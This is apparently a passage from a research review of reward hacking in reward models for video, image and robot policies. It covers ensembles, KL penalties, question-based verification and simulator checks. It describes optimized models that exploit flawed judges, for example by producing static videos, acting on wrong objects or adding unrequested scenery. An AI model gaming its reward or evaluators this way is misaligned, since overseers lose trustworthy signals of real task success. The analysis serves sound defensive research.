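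Motion also decreased in other training runs. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that applying the image scorer ImageReward to random frames lowered the amount of motion by more than 10 percentage points. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used a reward model built from the video generator's own internal features. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from .636 to .742 while Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, fell from 68 to 28, so the problem is not confined to vision-language models.

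Optimizing a reward does not always reduce motion, however. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) also built a reward from a video generator, but they trained it on professional judgements of motion quality and gave it every frame as input. Dynamic Degree rose from 22 to 68 on their own test set. Ordinary fine-tuning on real videos raised it to 44, and their method includes such fine-tuning, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain.

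Developers can also reward motion directly. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes a reward for the amount of motion, one of six separate rewards, to prevent static videos. But a motion score based on optical flow also rises when a face melts. Of the methods Fu and colleagues tested, the one with the highest Dynamic Degree (58.26) produced at least one video with badly deformed characters.

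A near-static video of a dog behind a cat might satisfy a frame-based reward for "the dog chases the cat". The video fails to follow the prompt because it omits the chase, but it doesn't show the wrong animal chasing. Near-static videos are therefore good evidence that rewards don't account for change over time, but much weaker evidence that they fail to distinguish actors or events.

### SoliReward and the spread of scores among good videos

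*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) traces reward hacking to how reward models learn from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes a winning video's score above a losing one's but doesn't limit how much winners' scores can differ. A reward model can therefore give a few good videos extremely high scores because they share an irrelevant feature, and the policy then learns to produce that feature.

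Comparisons between videos also produced noisy labels. Five annotators agreed 55% of the time when choosing between two videos, and 77% of the time when passing or failing one video on one criterion. Agreement corrected for chance rose less, from .35 to .49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

SoliReward builds its training pairs from these pass-or-fail labels. Every passing video beats every failing one, even if their prompts differ, and two passing videos count as a tie. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

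$$L = -\mu\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\mu$ is 1 for a pass against a fail and ½ for a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest at $\Delta=0$, where it is about 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 if the scores differ by 2. This pulls the scores of good videos together. Two failing videos never count as a tie, because one may be far worse than the other.

The researchers also changed how they extract the score. A learned query vector gathers information from one layer of the vision-language model, and the result becomes the query for a later layer. After four or five layers, they add a separate summary of the final layer and pass the sum to a reward head. They aim to combine fine visual detail with the meaning of the whole scene.

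On videos from other generators, this design was 80.1% accurate at judging physical plausibility and deformed subjects, compared with 71.6% for VideoAlign. It was only 60.3% accurate at judging agreement with the text, slightly below the best existing model. The improvement was therefore smallest on the criterion that includes relations and binding.

Adding ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but it had a larger effect on the generator trained with that reward. Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo and measured human fidelity, which covers anatomy, clothes and identity. The score was .843 before training, .869 after training on the reward without ties and .900 after training on the reward with ties. This supports their account of hacking, but human fidelity doesn't measure whether the person performs the right action.

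The cross-prompt pairs, like CLIP's training batches, are unlikely to help a model learn composition, because a video of a dog chasing a cat will almost never be paired with a clean video of the cat chasing the dog. Using pairs from the same prompt made little difference to accuracy, probably because two videos generated from one prompt also tend to differ in many ways.

### RewardDance and the variance of rewards

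In RewardDance, Wu and colleagues have a judge compare each new output with a reference, and use the judge's probability of answering "yes" as the reward. To find good references, they have the judge rank several outputs from the starting policy against each other.

They trained judges with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and used each to train the video generator Seedance 1.0. People then compared its videos with those from before training. With $G$, $S$ and $B$ as the numbers of better, equal and worse verdicts, the score is

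$$\frac{G-B}{G+S+B}$$

For videos made from text alone, the score for how well they matched the text was +28% with the smallest judge and +49% with the largest. For videos that continued a given image, it was +29% and +47%. Because humans judged the match, these scores are good evidence that larger judges help, but they don't separate relations from everything else in a prompt.

Wu and colleagues report that rewards remained widely spread late in training with the 26-billion-parameter judge but converged with the smallest judges. They interpret a wide spread as a sign that the judge resists hacking, and a narrow one as a sign that the policy has collapsed into uniform, high-scoring outputs.

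Reward variance can't show whether a judge checks relations. A judge of the colliding balls could ignore direction and give .9 to bright clips and .1 to dim ones. If half the clips are bright, the rewards have a variance of .16, although they contain no information about which ball moved first. If a policy always gets the collision right, a perfect judge would give every clip 1, and the variance would be zero. A larger judge may also just be more confident, which spreads its probabilities towards 0 and 1 for the same videos.

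RewardDance and SoliReward are concerned with different kinds of reward variance. RewardDance measures variance over a window of 1,000 training steps with many prompts, while SoliReward addresses differences among videos that people consider equally acceptable. SoliReward's loss removes large gaps among good videos, so its account of hacking is a reason to worry about that kind of variance rather than high variance in general. A single figure for total variance doesn't separate variance across good and bad videos, which is useful to a policy, from variance across equally good ones, which is mostly noise that the policy can exploit.

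RewardDance reports that after training with its large reward model, the image generator Seedream 3.0 passed 52% of GenEval's position prompts, up from 43%, and 44% of its prompts that assign colours to two objects, up from 31%. It passed 88% of the counting prompts. GenEval rejects some correct pictures, so the true rates are probably higher, but many relation and binding errors evidently remained.

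### Order, attributes and actors after training

Comparing a generator's videos from before and after training can show whether training made composition worse. VBench-2.0, an automatic benchmark for video generators, separately scores several abilities that depend on composition over time. Li, He and colleagues used it to test Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter generator, before and after training on VideoReward. They also trained Wan2.2 on IsoVRM-VR, a version of VideoReward trained further on their altered videos.

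| Ability | Videos | Before | VideoReward | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motions in the right order | 181 | 19.9% | 17.1% | 13.8% |
| Attribute that changes over time | 94 | 12.8% | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Position that changes over time | 69 | 27.5% | 47.8% | 30.4% |
| Interaction between people | 129 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 63.6% |

Training on VideoReward raised the number of correct videos for changing positions from 19 to 33. The number fell from 36 to 31 for order and from 12 to 11 for changing attributes, but both drops could easily be chance. The lack of improvement on order is roughly what one would expect from a reward that is barely sensitive to order, although order was already hard for this generator before training.

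The result for IsoVRM-VR is more surprising, because it was 89.5% accurate on shuffled clips, yet the generator trained on it got only 25 videos in the right order. This drop could also be chance, but there is no sign that rewarding the generator with a model that detects shuffled segments taught it to follow the order in the prompt. The result fits the suspicion that the reward model had learned to spot cuts.

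SoliReward reports a similar trade-off for colour. When Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on VideoAlign's text-alignment score, the model's overall semantic score on the older VBench benchmark rose from .733 to .742 and its score for showing several objects rose from .697 to .748, but its colour score fell from .873 to .827. With their own reward, the colour score rose to .908. VBench's colour prompts name only one object, such as a red bicycle, so the fall doesn't show that colours moved to the wrong objects.

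The next table applies the three conditions for showing that a policy has exploited a compositional blind spot.

| Failure | Reward | Fails on a pair | More common after training | Separate measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less motion in edited videos | Composite | Yes, in 97% of cases | Yes, motion fell by 61% | Optical flow |
| Near-static videos | HPSv3 on frames | Yes, by its formula | Yes | Optical flow |
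| Motions in the wrong order | VideoReward | Partly, on shuffled clips | Unclear, within chance | VBench-2.0 |
| Wrong colour | VideoAlign text alignment | Not tested on swapped colours | Yes | VBench |
| Actor and target exchanged | Any | Not tested | Not measured | None |

The cases in the top two rows meet all three conditions for motion, but the pairs differ in how much moves, not in how the parts combine. None of these experiments demonstrates an exploit of event order or actor binding. *T2V-CompBench* (2024), a benchmark for composition in video, has a category for assigning actions to the right actors, so the missing measurement could be made.

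Showing events in the wrong order remains a plausible exploit, because optimization preserves the ratio between outcomes that score the same. Suppose a prompt describes one ball hitting another, and the reward model gives the same score whichever ball moves first. A generator that starts out producing both versions equally often would end up producing clean videos in which the wrong ball moves first half the time.

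## Ensembles and limits on optimization

Developers can defend against a flawed reward by combining several reward models into an ensemble, so that one model's mistake counts for less, or by limiting how far training moves the policy. Both methods help against many kinds of reward hacking, but neither helps much when all the reward models make the same error about relations or attribute binding.

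### Ways to combine scores

Let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be the scores that $k$ judges give the same outcome. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: the mean $\bar r$, the minimum, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

If the judges answer yes or no, a majority vote is a natural fourth option.

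The mean assumes the judges' errors tend to cancel out. The minimum works if at least one judge doesn't overrate the outcome, but a single overly strict judge can give a good outcome a low score. A majority vote assumes most judges are right about each outcome, and the disagreement penalty assumes judges rarely make the same mistake on the same outcome.

Suppose three judges score pictures for the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere". A score above 0.5 counts as a vote to accept, and $\lambda = 0.5$.

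| Picture | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Vote | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | .8, .8, .8 | .80 | .80 | Accept | .80 |
| Correct, one judge too strict | .8, .8, .2 | .60 | .20 | Accept | .56 |
| Colours swapped, one judge misses it | .8, .2, .2 | .40 | .20 | Reject | .36 |
| Colours swapped, all judges miss it | .8, .8, .8 | .80 | .80 | Accept | .80 |

The top and bottom rows are identical, so no rule that uses only the scores can separate them.

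Preference models also need a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so each model can add its own constant to every score for a prompt without changing the choices it predicts. The lowest score in an ensemble may then come from the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

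### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean then has variance

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance from $\sigma^2$ to $.20\sigma^2$. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = .8$, averaging reduces the variance only to $.84\sigma^2$, and adding more judges cannot bring it below $.80\sigma^2$.

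The disagreement penalty has the same weakness. If the judges have the same average error, the expected variance among their scores is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(k-1)/k$, which is $.16\sigma^2$ for the five correlated judges. The other $.84\sigma^2$ is the error of the mean, which the penalty misses because it causes no disagreement.

Suppose three yes-or-no judges each wrongly accept a certain kind of scene 30% of the time. All three accept it 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if their errors are identical. A majority vote accepts it 21.6% of the time even when the errors are independent. Requiring all three to agree also rejects more correct scenes. If each judge independently accepts 90% of correct scenes, all three accept only 73% of them.

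Judges' errors can have a low correlation on ordinary outcomes but a high one on minimal pairs. For example, three judges could make unrelated mistakes on blurry pictures and the same mistake on every colour swap. Their $\rho$ would look small on a general test set, but training could still shift the policy towards colour swaps. A more useful test would be to have every judge score the same minimal pairs and count how often they fail on the same ones.

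Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that averaging works if the judges' errors are unbiased. As the number of judges grows, a policy optimized on their average comes to perform as well as one optimized on the true reward. If the judges share errors, the hacking persists. Their proof uses an exact form of the reweighting formula. For any quantity $g$ that depends on the outcome, optimizing reward $r$ with KL penalty $\beta$ changes its average by

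$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

Let $g$ be 1 for a picture with swapped colours and 0 otherwise. The left side is then the change in the rate of swaps, and a developer can compute the right side from the starting policy's pictures and their scores alone. The developer can therefore estimate, before training on a new ensemble, whether the added judge would reduce swaps in the ideal optimized policy.

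### Results from language models

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data. The models differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the reward head and the order of the data. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people.

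When the policy kept the best of up to 12,500 answers, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing disagreement among its models prevented any fall in the true score. Averaging the scores did not prevent a fall when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement each reduced overoptimization, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

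Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They then compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but they disagreed more on the outputs of optimized policies, especially if their pretraining differed.

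On a summarization task, the researchers used their largest reward models to choose the best of several summaries. An even larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single model made the choice, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% when the members did not share it. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum generally worked less well.

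Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent several exploits. When the policy was trained to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and became shorter and dropped numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Policies trained on individual ensemble members showed the same tendencies, so averaging the members could not remove them.

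A separate language model that had not been trained on the ensemble's preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which had been trained on them. An evaluator with training similar to the ensemble's can therefore miss some reward hacking.

### Ensembles that judge pictures and robots

Several widely used image rewards are built on CLIP. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the aesthetic score comes from a small network that takes CLIP's features as input. An average of the three therefore resembles the less diverse ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. Combining a preference scorer with an object detector adds a different kind of reward, but this only partly reduced hacking in the text-to-image paper's experiments.

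The drawer experiment in robotics suggests how two current reward models would behave together. Luo and colleagues measured these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the starting policy's attempts. The bottom row is the average of the two models' scores.

| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | .64 | .61 | .32 |
| RoboReward-8B | .95 | .95 | .79 |
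| Mean of the two | .80 | .78 | .56 |

Attempts on the wrong drawer still score far above the average attempt, so the reweighting formula predicts that optimizing the mean would make them more frequent. The minimum would probably be close to Robometer's score, because RoboReward's averages are higher throughout. A disagreement penalty could make the problem worse. The two models' averages differ by about .34 for wrong-drawer attempts but by roughly .54 for the other failures, so the penalty would probably be largest for attempts that did no harm. These predictions are based on the scores, and a training run could turn out differently.

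Combining Robometer with a different kind of model worked much better. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator labelled as successes or failures, including attempts by policies trained on learned rewards. The classifier's inputs are features of the policy's camera images. They multiplied its success probability by Robometer's, so a low score from either lowers the reward.

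The test used the starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The product raised success by 15.5 points and changed wrong-object failures by −0.6, which is within the margin of error. The classifier alone did as well as the product, so Robometer contributed little. The improvement came from the classifier, which gave low scores to attempts on the wrong drawer and required labels for this particular task.

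### A vote on animations

In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on an ensemble of vision-language models and had people check the results. The policies were language models that write Python code for short animations of physical scenes, such as a charged particle spiralling up the inside of a dome. The researchers built 7,659 scenes covering 52 physics concepts and checked the 334 test scenes by hand.

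Each policy first learned from examples of code whose animations had passed an automatic check. Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

1. The policy writes eight programs for a scene, and a computer runs them to produce videos.
2. Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V judge each video using 4 to 12 true-or-false statements, such as "Particle's speed visibly decreases as it spirals upwards".
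3. A majority vote of the three models determines the reward, which is 1 if every statement is true and 0 otherwise. Code that fails to run earns 0.
4. The GRPO algorithm makes the better-scoring programs more likely.

A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, evaluated the finished policies. People also judged the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter policy at every stage.

| Stage | Passed by the evaluator | Passed by people | Agreement |
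|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| After learning from examples | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

The human pass rate rose from 6.1% to 15.8%, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning made the animations better. People also passed more animations than the evaluator did, whereas we would expect the reverse if the policy had mainly learned to exploit the evaluator. For a policy with 32 billion parameters, agreement between the evaluator and people was 86.9% after reinforcement learning. On cases where every version of this policy produced a playable video, reinforcement learning raised the evaluator's pass rate from about 24% to 44%, so the improvement did not come only from producing more working code.

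Wang and colleagues found no clear sign of reward hacking. Their results count against the most damaging kind, in which the reward rises while people see no improvement. The evaluator agreed with people 88.7% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because an evaluator that rejected everything would have agreed more than 80% of the time. Given the gap between the pass rates and the level of disagreement, the evaluator could also have wrongly passed up to 3.3% of all outputs, or about 30% of the ones it passed.

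More importantly, the agreement rate is for the evaluator, not the vote that supplied the reward. Detecting exploitation of the vote would require comparing its verdicts with people's before and after training. The study reports that, on an untrained model's animations, Qwen3-VL agreed with people 84.3% of the time, InternVL3.5 83.4% and GLM-4.6V 84.5%. The accuracy of the vote also depends on how the judges' errors overlap. The vote would be wrong about 7% of the time if the errors were independent, about 16% if the judges always erred together, and 24% in the worst case, where exactly two judges are wrong whenever any is.

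The separate evaluator is not fully independent either, since Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL belong to the same model family. The researchers found that 36% of the evaluator's disagreements with people involved matching objects in the video to the wrong objects in the text. Another 6% concerned contact between objects, and 4% the direction of motion. If the three training judges have similar weaknesses, their combined vote would have them too.

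The design also can't show that specific compositional errors stayed rare. The human pass rate could rise while a growing share of the failures showed the right motion on the wrong object, much as success and wrong-object failures rose together in the drawer experiment. Reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, so the results are weak evidence about longer training. Because no run used just one of the three judges, the study can't show how much voting helped.

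### KL penalties, early stopping and smaller steps

Like a KL penalty, early stopping and smaller policy updates limit how far the policy moves without changing the reward.

By the reweighting formula, if a wrong outcome scores .05 more than a success, optimization multiplies the ratio of that outcome to successes by $e^{.05/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta = .05$ and 1.1 when $\beta = .5$. A stronger penalty (larger $\beta$) makes this factor smaller but never brings it below 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found more generally that the gap between optimizing a flawed reward and optimizing the true one grows exponentially in the size of the error and in $1/\beta$.

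A KL penalty works best against behaviour that the starting policy rarely produces. If an outcome's share of attempts rises from $p_0$ to $p$, the KL distance must be at least

$$p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

Raising the rate of an error from 0.01% to 25% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.7 nats from the original model, while raising it from 14% to 25% requires only 0.04. Many compositional errors need only a small divergence because they are already common in the original model. Image generators already swap colours, and robots already reach for the wrong object. This may be why a KL penalty preserved picture quality when Liu and colleagues trained an image generator, while a similar penalty might do little to prevent binding errors.

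Checkpoints from the drawer experiment show what early stopping would have achieved. The table gives changes in percentage points, again for the starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. KL distances are per-decision averages for the Robometer runs.

| Training round | KL distance | Robometer: success | Robometer: wrong object | With classifier: success | With classifier: wrong object |
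|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

With Robometer alone, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint. Stopping at round 20 would have kept 53% of the final increase in these failures but only about 37% of the final gain in success. The early changes are small and uncertain, but there is no sign of a safe period before wrong-object failures begin to rise. The runs with the classifier had no such increase, even though they moved slightly further from the starting policy.

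Smaller update steps would mostly have delayed the wrong-object failures. These failures accumulated over 40 rounds even though the training algorithm already adjusted its learning rate to keep the KL divergence of each update close to a small target.

Limiting optimization can even preserve an error. When wrong-object failures score slightly below success, their frequency can peak under moderate optimization, and a KL penalty or early stopping could leave the policy near that peak.

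Early stopping also needs a signal for when to stop. In the Robometer runs, average success was still rising at the last checkpoint, so a rule to stop when success fell would not have triggered. Developers would need to label a sample of attempts at each checkpoint and count the wrong-object failures separately.

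## Checking objects, attributes and relations separately

Structured verification splits the instruction into separate checks of objects, attributes and relations and scores each one, whereas an ensemble combines several scores for the whole instruction. A single wrong colour or position then lowers the score by a known amount, if the checks keep track of which object is which and their answers are reliable.

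### From an instruction to a score

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, describe a procedure of this kind for generated pictures:

1. A language model breaks the prompt into the smallest facts that a picture can confirm or contradict. "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" contains two objects, two attributes and one relation.
2. It turns each fact into a yes-or-no question.
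3. It records which questions depend on others. The colour of the cube, for instance, matters only if the picture contains a cube.
4. A vision-language model answers the questions, skipping any that depend on a question it has answered with "no".
5. A program combines the answers into one score.

The skipping rule prevents contradictions. Without it, models sometimes answered that a picture contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

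The cube and sphere need five questions. In this table, a skipped question counts as failed.

| Scene | Cube? | Sphere? | Cube red? | Sphere blue? | Cube on sphere? | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1 |
| Colours swapped | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | .6 | 0 |
| Positions swapped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | .8 | 0 |
| Red cube, no sphere | Yes | No | Yes | Skipped | Skipped | .4 | 0 |

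A picture of a blue sphere on a red cube gets an average score of 0.8 because four of the five facts are right and only the positions are swapped. Suppose a generator starts with 10% correct pictures, 20% with swapped positions and 70% without a sphere. By the reweighting formula at $1/\beta = 5$, using the average as the reward raises correct pictures to 48% but also raises swapped positions to 35%. Using the product raises correct pictures to 94% and reduces swapped positions to about 1%.

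The drawback of the product is that a picture earns no reward unless everything in it is right. If only 1% of pictures are correct, 79% of groups of 24 contain no correct picture and so provide no training signal.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem with their physics animations, where a single false statement meant no reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model initially failed all eight tries on every test scene, so it could have learned almost nothing from this reward. They first trained it on examples of working code, after which it passed at least once in eight tries on 18.3% of test scenes. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 34.4%. They also tried basing the reward on the fraction of true statements, and the reward rose steadily under both rules.

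*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* describes the main score of GenEval 2, the newer benchmark for image generators, as a geometric mean over the questions. If a judge gives "yes" a probability of .95 for each true fact and .05 for each false one, the scene with swapped positions scores .77 by the average, .53 by the geometric mean and .04 by the product. A single failure lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the average, but the geometric mean still separates bad pictures from worse ones.

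Even when the score is the product of the answers, it depends on a single answer if only the relation is wrong. If the judge gets each yes-or-no question right 95% of the time, independently, an image with swapped colours passes all five questions 0.2% of the time, because the judge has to make two mistakes. An image with swapped positions passes 4.1% of the time, because the judge has to make only one. A judge that always answers "yes" to the relation question will give the image with swapped positions full marks.

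### Questions that lose track of the object

Splitting a sentence into questions can lose the binding between objects and their attributes. For "a red cube on top of a blue cube", a poor parser might ask whether there is a cube, whether the cube is red, whether the cube is blue and whether one cube is on top of another. All four answers are also "yes" when the blue cube is on top. Because the questions don't link color to position, even a vision-language model that answers them all correctly can't detect the error. A question such as "Is the upper cube red?" would distinguish the two cubes.

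Lin and colleagues found this fault in real question lists. One Winoground caption describes someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, and the paired caption swaps the two moods. The Davidsonian method produced the question "is the someone happy?", which doesn't distinguish the two photographs because each shows a happy person.

The answering model can add its own bias toward "yes". On Winoground, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions whose correct answer was "no". Vague questions may explain some of these errors, since "yes" is a reasonable answer when the question could refer to either person.

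A parser can also leave out a fact. Cho and colleagues had experts compare the generated questions for 30 prompts with facts that people had listed by hand. The questions covered every fact, and 92.2% of the questions matched a fact. When GPT-3.5 made the comparison on 160 prompts, the questions covered 96.0% of the facts. At that rate, if omissions were independent, a prompt with five facts would lack at least one question about 18% of the time. If the missing question concerns the relation, a reward that multiplies the question scores gives full marks to an image with the objects' positions swapped.

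Coverage is still a problem in newer training data. When Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the scenes they used for reinforcement learning, only 80% met their standards. Most faults in their training data were ambiguous descriptions or statements that did not cover the whole scene.

*CompAlign* (2025) uses larger questions. It splits a prompt with four objects into four questions, each covering an object's presence, its attributes and its position in three dimensions. This keeps a colour attached to its object, but it's unclear from a "no" which part failed. Cho and colleagues advise against combined questions for that reason.

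### Agreement with people

*TIFA* (2023) was an early version of the question list, without dependencies between questions. It came with 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. Cho and colleagues report a Kendall's $\tau$ of .47 between its scores and human ratings, compared with .23 for CLIP similarity.

Experts judged that 96.5% of the Davidsonian method's questions were about a single fact, compared with 78.5% for *TIFA*, and the method produced far fewer duplicates. The better questions improved agreement with human ratings only for some answering models. With PaLI, the rank correlation rose from .43 to .57, but with InstructBLIP it was .46 for the older questions and .44 for the new ones.

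PaLI gave the same answer as people to 83.6% of questions about colour, 78.3% about spatial relations, 70.3% about actions and 67.4% about counts. It also overrated Stable Diffusion 2.1, judging that its images satisfied 80.5% of the questions, while people put the figure at 59.1%. Such overestimates would give undeserved reward to a model optimized against PaLI's answers.

VQAScore, by Lin and colleagues, puts the whole prompt into one question instead of splitting it. They compared it with question lists on Winoground's image score, where guessing gives 25%, using the same answering models for both methods.

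| Answering model | TIFA questions | Davidsonian questions | One whole-prompt question |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16.3% | 15.3% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 16.8% | 41.3% |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 19.3% | 11.5% | 57.5% |

The whole-prompt question did at least twice as well with every model. Part of the gap arises because Winoground gives no credit for ties. A short list of yes-or-no answers often gives two pictures the same total, whereas the whole-prompt question produces probabilities, which are almost never equal. The table therefore shows that these question lists worked badly on hard sentences, but not that splitting a sentence is always worse. A whole-prompt question doesn't show which requirement failed.

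The answering models in that comparison are old. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that needed close inspection, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it had to base its answer on evidence from the image. How the judge reaches an answer can therefore matter as much as how the question is worded.

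Three judges in that study agreed with one another on more than 96% of the questions. If each disagreed with people 4.7% of the time and their errors were independent, two judges would agree only about 91% of the time. If the judges are about equally accurate, any two of them therefore share more than half of their disagreements with people. The people may be wrong in some of these shared cases, but a vote among the judges would not correct the rest.

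Relations remain a large source of error even when the judge has an explicit list. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared Gemini's verdicts with human verdicts on 1,200 checks and found 168 disagreements. Compositional and relational cases made up 53% of the disagreements, or about 7% of all checks.

Detector-based checks such as GenEval's can show whether the right object has the right colour, because a program tests the colour inside the region the detector marked. These checks fail when the detector fails, which *DynEval* (2026) names as a weakness of GenEval. Boxes around objects also cannot show many relations, such as one animal chasing another.

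### Training on the answers

*Selftok* (2025) trains an image generator with rewards from two kinds of check. For prompts with a clear structure, such as "3 clocks and 1 dog", a program scores what a detector finds. For more complex prompts, InternVL or GPT-4o answers questions about the picture and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. This split makes sense because a detector is most useful when the prompt fits a fixed template.

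Training on GenEval's own checks gave large gains on new objects and smaller gains on a different benchmark. Gains can also carry over when the training prompts look nothing like the test. Su and colleagues used their own reward model to train a generator on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of ordinary user requests. The generator's GenEval results improved consistently, and learning GenEval's templates can't explain that improvement.

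A checklist covers only what the prompt specifies, so the policy can change anything else without losing reward. For example, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* shows distorted objects. More questions about the cube and the sphere would not have detected such faults.

A reward also reduces the whole checklist to one number, which doesn't show which requirement failed. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a vision-language critic identifies the failed requirement and writes a fuller prompt. If a picture shows three monkeys and the user wanted four, the new prompt specifies four. The generator then learns to produce from the user's prompt what it would have produced from the critic's. This method needs only one picture per prompt. With only one picture, ordinary reinforcement learning on the fraction of satisfied questions failed because it had no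 other picture to compare it with.

The richer feedback created a new problem because the critic added unrequested scenery or lighting in 59% to 74% of its rewrites, and the generator learned to add them too. To measure the effect, the researchers instructed a critic to include a sunset in every rewrite. Sunsets went from 2.2% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures to more than 80% by the fifth round of training, while the model's composition score barely improved or got worse. A question list made from the prompt "four brown monkeys" contains nothing about sunsets, so it can't detect the change.

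Their remedy is a minimal pair. The critic writes one sentence with a gap, and the researchers fill it once with the intended fact ("four") and once with the observed error ("three"). The generator learns only from the difference between the two versions, so the scenery they share cancels out. On 400 held-out GenEval 2 prompts, this raised the geometric-mean score by 11.4 points for Qwen-Image, 11.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.9 for the smaller FLUX.2-klein. With the sunset critic, sunsets stayed below 4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. But the critic and the benchmark's main judge are both Qwen3-VL models, so some of the gain could come from shared errors.

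### Checking the physical state

In a simulator, a program can read the answer from the positions of the objects. Luo and colleagues use such a check in their stacking task. An attempt succeeds only if the red cube meets all of these conditions for the last three control steps:

- It lies within 6 mm of the right position and 12 mm of the right height.
- It tilts by no more than 20 degrees.
- It touches the block.
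- It doesn't touch the gripper.

The last condition excludes cases where the robot is still holding the cube in place. The program applies the same test to the decoy cube to count wrong-object stacks.

The program can't mix up the cubes, because each has its own entry in the simulator's record. Somebody still has to write the conditions for every relation and decide which entry "the bright red cube" refers to. Mistakes in that code can also cause reward hacking, as when an early Lego-stacking robot earned the reward for lifting its brick by flipping it over.

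### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues found a way to use the simulator without writing a success condition. They remove the credit that Robometer gives for acting on the wrong object by changing the frames it scores:

1. The robot finishes its attempt, and the simulator keeps a record of every step.
2. For each of the eight frames that Robometer will receive, the simulator restores the recorded state at that moment.
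3. It returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. The robot and the named objects stay where they were.
4. It renders the frame again.
5. Robometer scores the new frames with the original instruction, and its success probability for the last frame is the reward.

If the robot stacked the decoy, the new frames show the decoy at its starting place and nothing on the block. If it opened the upper drawer when told to open the middle one, they show the upper drawer as it was at the start. The method needs no outcome labels and no further training of the reward model.

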